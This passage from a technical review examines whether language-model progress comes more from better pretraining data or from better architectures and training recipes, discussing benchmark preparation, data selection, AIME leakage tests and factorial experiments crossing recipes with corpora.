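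Alternatively, fine-tuning may make all models more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. On average, any two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% of the time afterwards. The base models' loss on text from 2025, measured before any fine-tuning, also predicted their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with about 89% agreement.

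Fine-tuning therefore preserves important differences between models. But the models in this study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the main factor behind their scores rose with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues did not compare generations at equal compute, so their results don't rule out that fine-tuning hides a smaller difference between generations.

The regression can also miss efficiency gains because it counts only total compute. Developers of newer models often train smaller networks on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law, which should lower performance for the compute used. Yet Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B at similar compute, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found, which suggests some improvement in methods or data that ψ doesn't capture. The smaller model is also much cheaper to run.

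Equal practice was less effective on harder benchmarks. Newer models led on all five that the researchers tested:

- On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a reasoning test, the remaining gap was 0.2 points or less.
- On BIG-Bench Hard, the gap fell by 40% to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.
- On MMLU-Pro, it fell by only 19%, to 2.4 points, and remained significant.
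- On MATH Level 5, it fell by a third and also remained significant.

The practice data may have suited the last two tests less well. Most of the practice questions had four options, but MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. This only partly supports the explanation, because two thirds of the gap was still there. Some of the newer models' lead on these tests could reflect better architectures, training recipes or general text. Differences in preparation may also contribute to the developer effects that Mertens and colleagues estimated on MMLU-Pro.

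### Resemblance in pretraining and measures based on loss

Fine-tuning adds test-like data after pretraining, but developers can get a similar effect by choosing which web pages to pretrain on. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ranked web pages by similarity to the training questions of ten benchmarks. They removed text that overlapped with the test questions and trained over 500 models to compare this method with others.

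The selected text gave a compute multiplier of 4.7× over unfiltered web text and 2.1× over DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered corpus. These gains didn't depend on a new architecture or on close copies of the questions, since even the highest-ranked pages were only moderately similar to the questions.

DCLM-Baseline had already benefited from some resemblance to benchmarks. Its developers trained their quality filter partly on instruction data, which they chose by testing candidates on benchmarks. The two multipliers imply that this corpus was worth about 2.2× over unfiltered text. So "higher quality" can partly mean closer to the test, although the gains sometimes extend to other benchmarks. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected pages similar to 39 other benchmarks, their models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. Selecting for the ten directly gave the best scores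 on them but weakened broader capabilities. The choice of benchmark therefore also affects experiments that vary architecture and corpus separately.

The results for MMLU and GSM8K can't be applied to regressions on loss, such as that of Ho and colleagues. There is little reason to expect practice with multiple-choice questions to improve predictions of Wikipedia articles. Zhang and colleagues point out that instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making perplexity on general text worse. Test-like data could therefore explain nearly all of the date effect on a benchmark but almost none of it on loss. Training data can also resemble the test when the measure is loss, as when models train on Wikipedia text and are tested on the WikiText benchmarks.

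### Later models and the AIME test

The newest of the 56 models date from June 2024, and none was trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and they still have reasons to prepare their models for benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyzes this competition mathematically and proves that current benchmarks create a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer could always gain by changing its strategy. If evaluators tune every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks models by their underlying quality.

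It is difficult to repeat the intervention on leading commercial models, because some companies don't easily allow fine-tuning and many newer benchmarks have no training questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses published scores to look for a narrower problem, inflated results on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The test compares each model's AIME score y with its score m on MATH-500, an older mathematics benchmark:

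$$\text{logit}(y_i) = a + b\,\text{logit}(m_i) + \gamma P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

P is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025, when the AIME problems became available, and γ is now the shift in those models' AIME scores. All the models are newer than MATH-500, so any of them could have learned from leaked MATH-500 questions. Only the later models could have learned from leaked AIME problems, which would make their AIME scores higher than their MATH-500 scores predict.

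Among 90 observations, the estimated shift was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). By the usual approximation, that p-value implies a 95% interval from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimated shift. The study finds no clear evidence of inflation but doesn't rule out a modest amount.

Even a precise estimate of zero for γ would not rule out training on the test task. If developers added many competition problems to their training data, scores on AIME and MATH-500 could rise together and leave γ unchanged. A positive estimate would also be ambiguous, because better reasoning methods might help more on AIME than on MATH-500. The indicator for possible leakage marks models released after the competition, so it also separates newer models from older ones.

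## Experiments that vary architecture and corpus separately

Released models come only in the combinations of architecture and corpus that their developers chose. Researchers who train their own models can change either one while keeping the other fixed, or train every pairing. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) puts the cost of training an 8-billion-parameter model once on a trillion tokens at roughly $100,000, so most of these experiments use much smaller models.

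### New architectures on one corpus

Gundlach and colleagues kept the corpus fixed by training every model on C4 with the same tokenizer, and measured how much compute each one needed to reach a given loss. In one set of experiments, they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. Normalizing before each layer instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for the AdamW optimizer compared with the older SGD, 1.44 for rotary position encoding compared with the original kind, and 1.17 for the SwiGLU activation function. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

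They then changed several components at once, and the joint gain was much smaller than the product of the separate gains:

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Measured joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| Early transformer to modern transformer | 3.55× | 1.33× |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7× | 7.9× |

Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an analogy. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Similarly, an old component may do more harm in a modern network than in its original one, so replacing components one at a time exaggerates the value of each. The size of the shortfall depends on the method, though. The joint gains in the table come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training curves give joint gains of 2.7× for the first row and 5.9× for the second, which makes the shortfall in the first row only about a third as large.

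The compute advantage of transformers over LSTMs also grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to match the loss a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as much at a lower loss that takes a transformer roughly 30 times more compute to reach. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to transformers therefore changed the slope a lot, while later refinements to the transformer hardly changed it.

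Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they find that switching from LSTMs to early transformers raises compute efficiency 352×, and balancing parameters and training tokens better raises it another 3.7×. Everything else they count contributes a further 2.6×, including an estimate of 2× for mixture-of-experts designs taken from other studies. Together these gains multiply to 3,360×, down from 6,930× in an earlier version of the paper. This leaves a factor of 6.5 in Ho and colleagues' 22,000× unexplained, up from 3.2 in the earlier version.

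The extrapolation is fragile because the curves extend almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The largest models in these runs had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the curves kept their values at 10¹⁶ FLOP but the difference between their exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485× or 35,860×. Both 3,360× and 22,000× lie well within that range, so neither their rough agreement nor the remaining gap between them is strong evidence about data.

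The 3,360× figure excludes gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the corpus, and they judged the published estimates for data selection, at most 3×, too uncertain to include. They base that limit on *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), where most older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency. But they also cite a gain of about 10× for the new corpus introduced in that paper, so 3× describes the differences among older corpora better than the progress since.

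Even if the 3× estimate for data were correct, data's share of progress would not be fixed. Measured in logarithms, 3× is about 35% of the combined gain when everything else contributes 7.9×, and about 12% when everything else contributes 3,360×. The corpus is equally good in both cases, so the share changes only because the scale of the comparison does.

The rate of progress depends on the reference model in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at 2×, so the rate of progress is zero.

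### Why loss on a common text can miss better data

Testing every model's loss on the same text is a fair way to compare architectures that share a corpus. It is much less fair to corpora. The expected loss of a model p on a test text with distribution q is

$$L = H(q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

H(q) is the lowest possible loss on that text. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities in that text. A model that had learned its training corpus perfectly would still have a positive divergence if the corpus differed from the test text.

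Suppose an analyst tests every model on ordinary web pages, and one developer removes advertising and forum chatter from its corpus and adds worked mathematics problems. That developer's model may become much better at mathematics and slightly worse at predicting advertisements. Its loss on web pages could rise, because they contain far more advertising than mathematics. If two architectures learn from the same corpus, the mismatch between the corpus and the test pages affects both, and the difference in loss mostly reflects how well each architecture learns.

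Yandex's Alice AI team found in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) that loss can be a poor guide to benchmark scores even when the test text comes from the training corpus. The team ranked trial models by their loss on held-out training documents and by their average benchmark score, and the two rankings agreed only 42% of the time. When the team used loss on text closer to the benchmarks, agreement rose to between 87% and 94%. The team chose some of this text because loss on it agreed with benchmark scores, so the higher figures probably overstate the agreement. The trials were part of a search for good learning rates and batch sizes, so they do not measure how well loss predicts benchmark scores when the corpus changes.

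Gundlach and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about architecture and recipe, but they can't rule out a large benchmark gain from better data. Benchmarks, in turn, can overstate the gain from data, because scores rise when the training text resembles the test.

### New corpora under one recipe

Li and colleagues kept the architecture, training recipe and compute fixed at each of five scales and varied only the corpus. With 7 billion parameters and about 280 billion training tokens, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3% on MMLU, and one trained on their own DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8%. Architecture can't explain this 13.5-point difference, because both models used the same one. Corpora that did well with this transformer also tended to do well with a Gemma-like transformer and with Mamba. This makes the ranking of corpora more reliable, although the size of each gain could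 still differ between architectures.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to test whether small experiments can identify the best corpus for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three random seeds (which set the starting weights and the order of the data). For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the corpus that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, where training took roughly 40 times as much compute. Small experiments are therefore useful, though imperfect, for choosing a corpus.

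### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han varied both architecture and corpus in the same experiment, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 8 September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one publicly documented way of building a model and one public corpus. They then trained a model for each of the 49 combinations.

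In these experiments, a "model recipe" includes both the architecture and the training recipe. The oldest recipe is GPT-2's and the newest is OLMo 2's. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a much larger collection.

Released models lie close to the diagonal of this grid, because developers usually combine a recent recipe with recent text. GPT-2 was trained on the original version of OpenWebText, and GPT-NeoX on the Pile. The seven diagonal cells alone would show how much models improved overall, but recipe and corpus would be perfectly collinear. The other 42 cells separate the two effects by filling in the kind of models missing from the two-by-two example. They include combinations that developers had little reason to build, such as GPT-2's recipe with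 UltraFineWeb.

Patel and Han trained the full grid at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To measure compute multipliers, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens for each combination. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so neither could contribute to the measured gains.

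They could not compare the models by loss on one text, for the reason given above, so they used the average score on OLMES, the ten multiple-choice benchmarks that Magnusson and colleagues also used. For each newer recipe or corpus, they found the smallest budget at which it matched the reference's score. The multiplier is the ratio of the two budgets.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better corpora gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of better model recipes gave a 3.7× gain. The data multiplier is 3.24 times as large, but on a logarithmic scale, where successive gains add, the gain from data is 1.9 times the gain from recipes.

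This result conflicts with Gundlach and colleagues' result less than it seems to. Their largest architectural gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and GPT-2 was already a transformer. For changes made after the first transformers, both experiments found modest gains, 1.3× to 2.7× in one and 3.7× in the other. The share of progress attributed to architecture therefore depends heavily on whether the analysis starts in 2012 or 2019.

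### The joint gain and the order of attribution

Patel and Han also express their results as yearly rates. Model recipes improved by 1.24× a year, corpora by 1.51×, and the two together by 1.57×. They measured the last figure directly, by comparing the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 recipe and corpus. Over six years it compounds to

$$1.57^6 \approx 15$$

If the gains were independent, the total would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. The measured total is a third of that, and only slightly more than the data gain alone. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The one-standard-deviation interval for the joint rate corresponds to about 11× to 20×, while even the low ends of the two separate intervals multiply to 26×.

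When the joint gain differs from the product of the separate gains, the credit each change gets depends on which comes first. For illustration, suppose Patel and Han measured the 12.0× with the 2019 recipe and the 3.7× on the 2019 corpus. A developer who changed the corpus first would gain 12× from data, leaving 15/12, or 1.25×, of the 15× joint gain for the recipe. A developer who changed the recipe first would gain 3.7× from the recipe, leaving 15/3.7, or about 4×, for data.

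| Order of the changes | Credit to data | Credit to model recipe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New corpus, then new recipe | 12× | 1.25× | 15× |
| New recipe, then new corpus | 4× | 3.7× | 15× |
| Average of the two orders, in logarithms | 7× | 2.2× | 15× |

Data's share of the total, measured in logarithms, is 92% in the first row and 52% in the second. The last row averages the two orders, as the Shapley values in the regressions do, and puts data's share at 72%. The average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't describe the gain any developer would get. For example, a developer who already had the best 2025 corpus would gain only 1.25× by updating the recipe.

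These figures are illustrative because Patel and Han do not state which corpus they held fixed for the 3.7×, or which recipe for the 12.0×. If they used the newest corpus and recipe instead, a better corpus would give a gain of only 4× with the 2019 recipe but 12× with the 2025 recipe, and the new recipe would give 1.25× on the old corpus but 3.7× on the new one. Better data and better recipes would then reinforce each other, whereas under the first assumption they partly substitute for each other.

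The recipe comparison, at least, may have used recent text, since Patel and Han mention comparing GPT-2's and GPT-NeoX's recipes by their loss on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus from 2024. The averages of 7× and 2.2× are the same under both assumptions, because the large and small estimates switch places. None of these splits would be exact if the fixed recipe or corpus came from the middle of the period, or if the joint rate came from a different compute budget.

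Differences in scale could also explain the shortfall. The newest recipe on the newest corpus needs about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the 2019 combination at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If new recipes help less in such small runs, the joint multiplier will be lower than the product of the separate multipliers, even if the recipe and corpus do not interact at any given scale.

### How much an additive fit can hide

Patel and Han conclude that gains from data and model recipes are mostly independent. They base this on a regression across the 49 cells of the grid:

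$$S_{ij} = \mu + a_i + d_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

S is the OLMES score, μ the overall average, a the effect of model recipe i, and d the effect of corpus j. This simple sum explains 88% of the variance in scores, or about 84% after a correction for the number of coefficients. The remaining 12% contains both interactions and noise. Patel and Han trained only one model per cell of the grid, with one seed, so the two can't be separated. (They used at least three seeds for the curves behind the multipliers.)

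Even if an additive fit explains a high percentage of the variance, this is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because most cells in the grid are far from the corner where an interaction would be strongest. Suppose that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, that both gains accumulate in six equal steps, and that the shortfall grows steadily with both. An interaction strong enough to reduce the combined gain from 44× to 15× would then account for only about 3% of the variance across the grid. The additive fit is therefore compatible with a large shortfall and can't show that the order of attribution doesn't matter.

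Li and colleagues provide a smaller grid with all four cells. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text with and without their quality filter, each under two settings of the learning rate and weight decay. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old settings | 25.4% | 29.2% |
| New settings | 25.5% | 38.3% |

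Li and colleagues describe the two improvements as independent, but the MMLU scores show a strong interaction. The filter alone adds 3.8 points and the new settings alone add 0.1, while both together add 12.9. An analyst could therefore credit the new settings with 0.1 points if they are added before the filter, or 9.1 if they are added after it. On the paper's average of 22 easier tests, the separate gains are 2.7 and 1.4 points and the joint gain is 5.8, much closer to their sum of 4.1. Part of the MMLU interaction probably arises because a model that can barely beat guessing shows no benefit from a small improvement.

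Interactions can also occur within what Patel and Han count as one model recipe. *Cramming* (2022) describes an attempt to train a BERT-type model on a single graphics processor in one day. The researchers tried to measure the value of their changes by restoring the original architecture or the original training settings, but the two depended on each other. Their fast learning-rate schedule worked only if normalization came before each layer, so they had to keep a few of the new changes even in the "original" versions. The 3.7× therefore can't be read as the effect of architecture alone, and dividing it further would raise the same problem of order.

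Some apparent interactions between architecture and data come from differences in initialization. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment on whether removing part of the attention mechanism changed the benefit of a data treatment. The estimated interaction was −0.69. The researchers had used the same random seed for both architectures, but the two programs drew random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 shared sets of weights started with different values. After the researchers copied the starting weights from one network to the other, the estimate became +0.07, with an interval that included zero. Using the same seed therefore does not guarantee that two architectures start with the same shared weights, and researchers cannot detect the problem with only one run per cell.

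Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most of the OLMES tasks, even for models with 1 billion parameters. Averaging over ten tasks reduces this noise, but individual cells in a one-seed grid still deserve little weight.

### Small models and missing gains

Patel and Han list several reasons why their multipliers may not apply to commercial models, the most important of which is scale. Meta trained Llama 3 405B with nearly 4 million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest budget. A network at their scale has roughly 300 million parameters and needs only about 6 billion training tokens, so even OpenWebText is large enough to train it without repeating data, though it would be far too small for a frontier model.

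The value of careful filtering may fall as models grow. Patel and Han argue that a small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from a much broader collection. Aggressive filtering also leaves less text, so a developer who needs trillions of tokens may have to train on the same text many times. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on the Pile gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText, although the Pile is larger and more diverse. They expect the Pile to give better results at a large enough scale.

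They also think that compute multipliers undervalue model improvements because many changes, such as Ai2's stability measures for OLMo 2, matter mainly in large runs. The Alice AI team's report gives another example. When the team trained at the learning rate its small experiments had predicted, the loss suddenly jumped, which had not happened in smaller models. Adding a penalty on large values inside the network solved the problem. In a small experiment, the penalty would have had a multiplier of about 1×, but without it the team might not have been able to use that learning rate at full size.

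Allen-Zhu's experiments support the same conclusion. Differences between carefully tuned architectures almost disappeared when models with 1.3 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens, even though those runs used about 80 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. The differences became measurable with 1 to 2 trillion tokens. With that much training data, Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens, improved the average score on 13 benchmarks in all eight matched comparisons of transformers. At 8 billion parameters, they reduced the tokens needed to reach a given MMLU score by about 30%, a multiplier of roughly 1.4×.

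The same study gives reasons to doubt that architecture overtakes data at larger scales. Canon layers raised the benchmark average by 0.8 to 1.5 points, but the choice of corpus made a larger difference in Nvidia results that Allen-Zhu cites. Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, the one trained on Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus scored 3 points above the one trained on DCLM and 7 above the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, on a similar average. Canon layers are only one architectural change, however, so this comparison can't show how several years of architectural changes would compare with several years of better text.

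The Alice AI team tested data and architecture by training four versions of a mixture-of-experts model on 2 trillion tokens each. Each run used about 3,600 times Patel and Han's largest budget. Starting from an existing architecture and an older corpus, the team added its new corpus, then its new architecture, then new hyperparameters (mainly the learning rate and batch size). The table gives average scores in percent.

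| | Baseline | New corpus | New architecture as well | New hyperparameters as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.25 | 60.08 | 61.35 | 62.30 |
| Mathematics | 68.83 | 72.77 | 72.07 | 75.40 |
| Programming | 74.68 | 79.20 | 81.98 | 80.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.35 | 55.75 | 59.05 | 58.05 |
| Average of the four | 63.03 | 66.95 | 68.61 | 69.12 |

The new corpus produced 3.9 of the 6.1 points gained overall, or 64%. This is good evidence that better text still matters a great deal at this scale. But on MMLU-Pro, the new architecture added more than the new corpus (3.3 points compared with 2.4). The baseline architecture was also recent, so the experiment covers a much shorter period of architectural progress than Patel and Han's.

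The team presents each step as the contribution of one change, but it tested only one of the six possible orders. Mathematics scores fell slightly with the new architecture, then rose by 3.3 points with the new hyperparameters. The old hyperparameters may have suited the new architecture badly, in which case some of the 3.3-point gain came from combining the new architecture with the new hyperparameters. To average over all six orders, the team would have needed to test all eight combinations of old and new.

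The choice of tests limits Patel and Han's result too. OLMES consists of relatively easy questions, and different training text could work better for programming or problem-solving. The designers of the filters behind several newer corpora checked their choices against benchmarks, so part of the 12.0× figure probably comes from text that resembles the test. Multiple-choice tests can also miss what an architecture does well. In Allen-Zhu's runs, some models without standard attention matched or beat transformers on the usual benchmarks but were worse at finding a birth year stated earlier in a passage of only about 500 tokens.

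Tuning adds further uncertainty, especially for the model recipes. Patel and Han searched for good learning rates at a few sizes and fitted a formula to the results, except for OLMo 2, where they used the settings Ai2 published for small models. They warn that the true uncertainty in the recipe multipliers is larger than their error bars. GPT-NeoX's recipe did better than GPT-2's at every budget except the largest, where it did worse, and Patel and Han's version of GPT-3 was unstable on the Pile. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's with the same data and budget, which suggests how much tuning can matter. That difference is almost as large as the one between Nemotron-CC and DCLM.

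The choice of recipes and corpora also affects the totals. Patel and Han selected one of each per year and do not claim that these were the best available. Most of the corpora are selections from the same web crawl. The experiment did not cover newly written expert text, methods for generating synthetic text, better tokenizers, long contexts or any post-training. These omissions help explain why the joint rate of 1.57× a year is so far below Ho and colleagues' 3×, which would compound to about 730× over the same six years.

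Few responses have been published so far. One reader argued in a comment that the experiment should have compared the models by perplexity, but that would favour corpora that resemble the analyst's chosen test text. Gundlach and colleagues cite the experiment in the latest version of their paper as a sign that newer corpora may be worth more than older estimates suggest. No other group appears to have repeated the full grid.

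An informal estimate from seven months earlier also attributes more to data than to algorithms, but by a smaller margin. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on Li and colleagues' 22-test average for about one six-hundredth of the original training cost. Its guess is that better data contributed 8×, better learning algorithms 5×, and cheaper hardware and more efficient software the remaining 15×. Nobody checked this guess by training nanochat's network on GPT-2's text.
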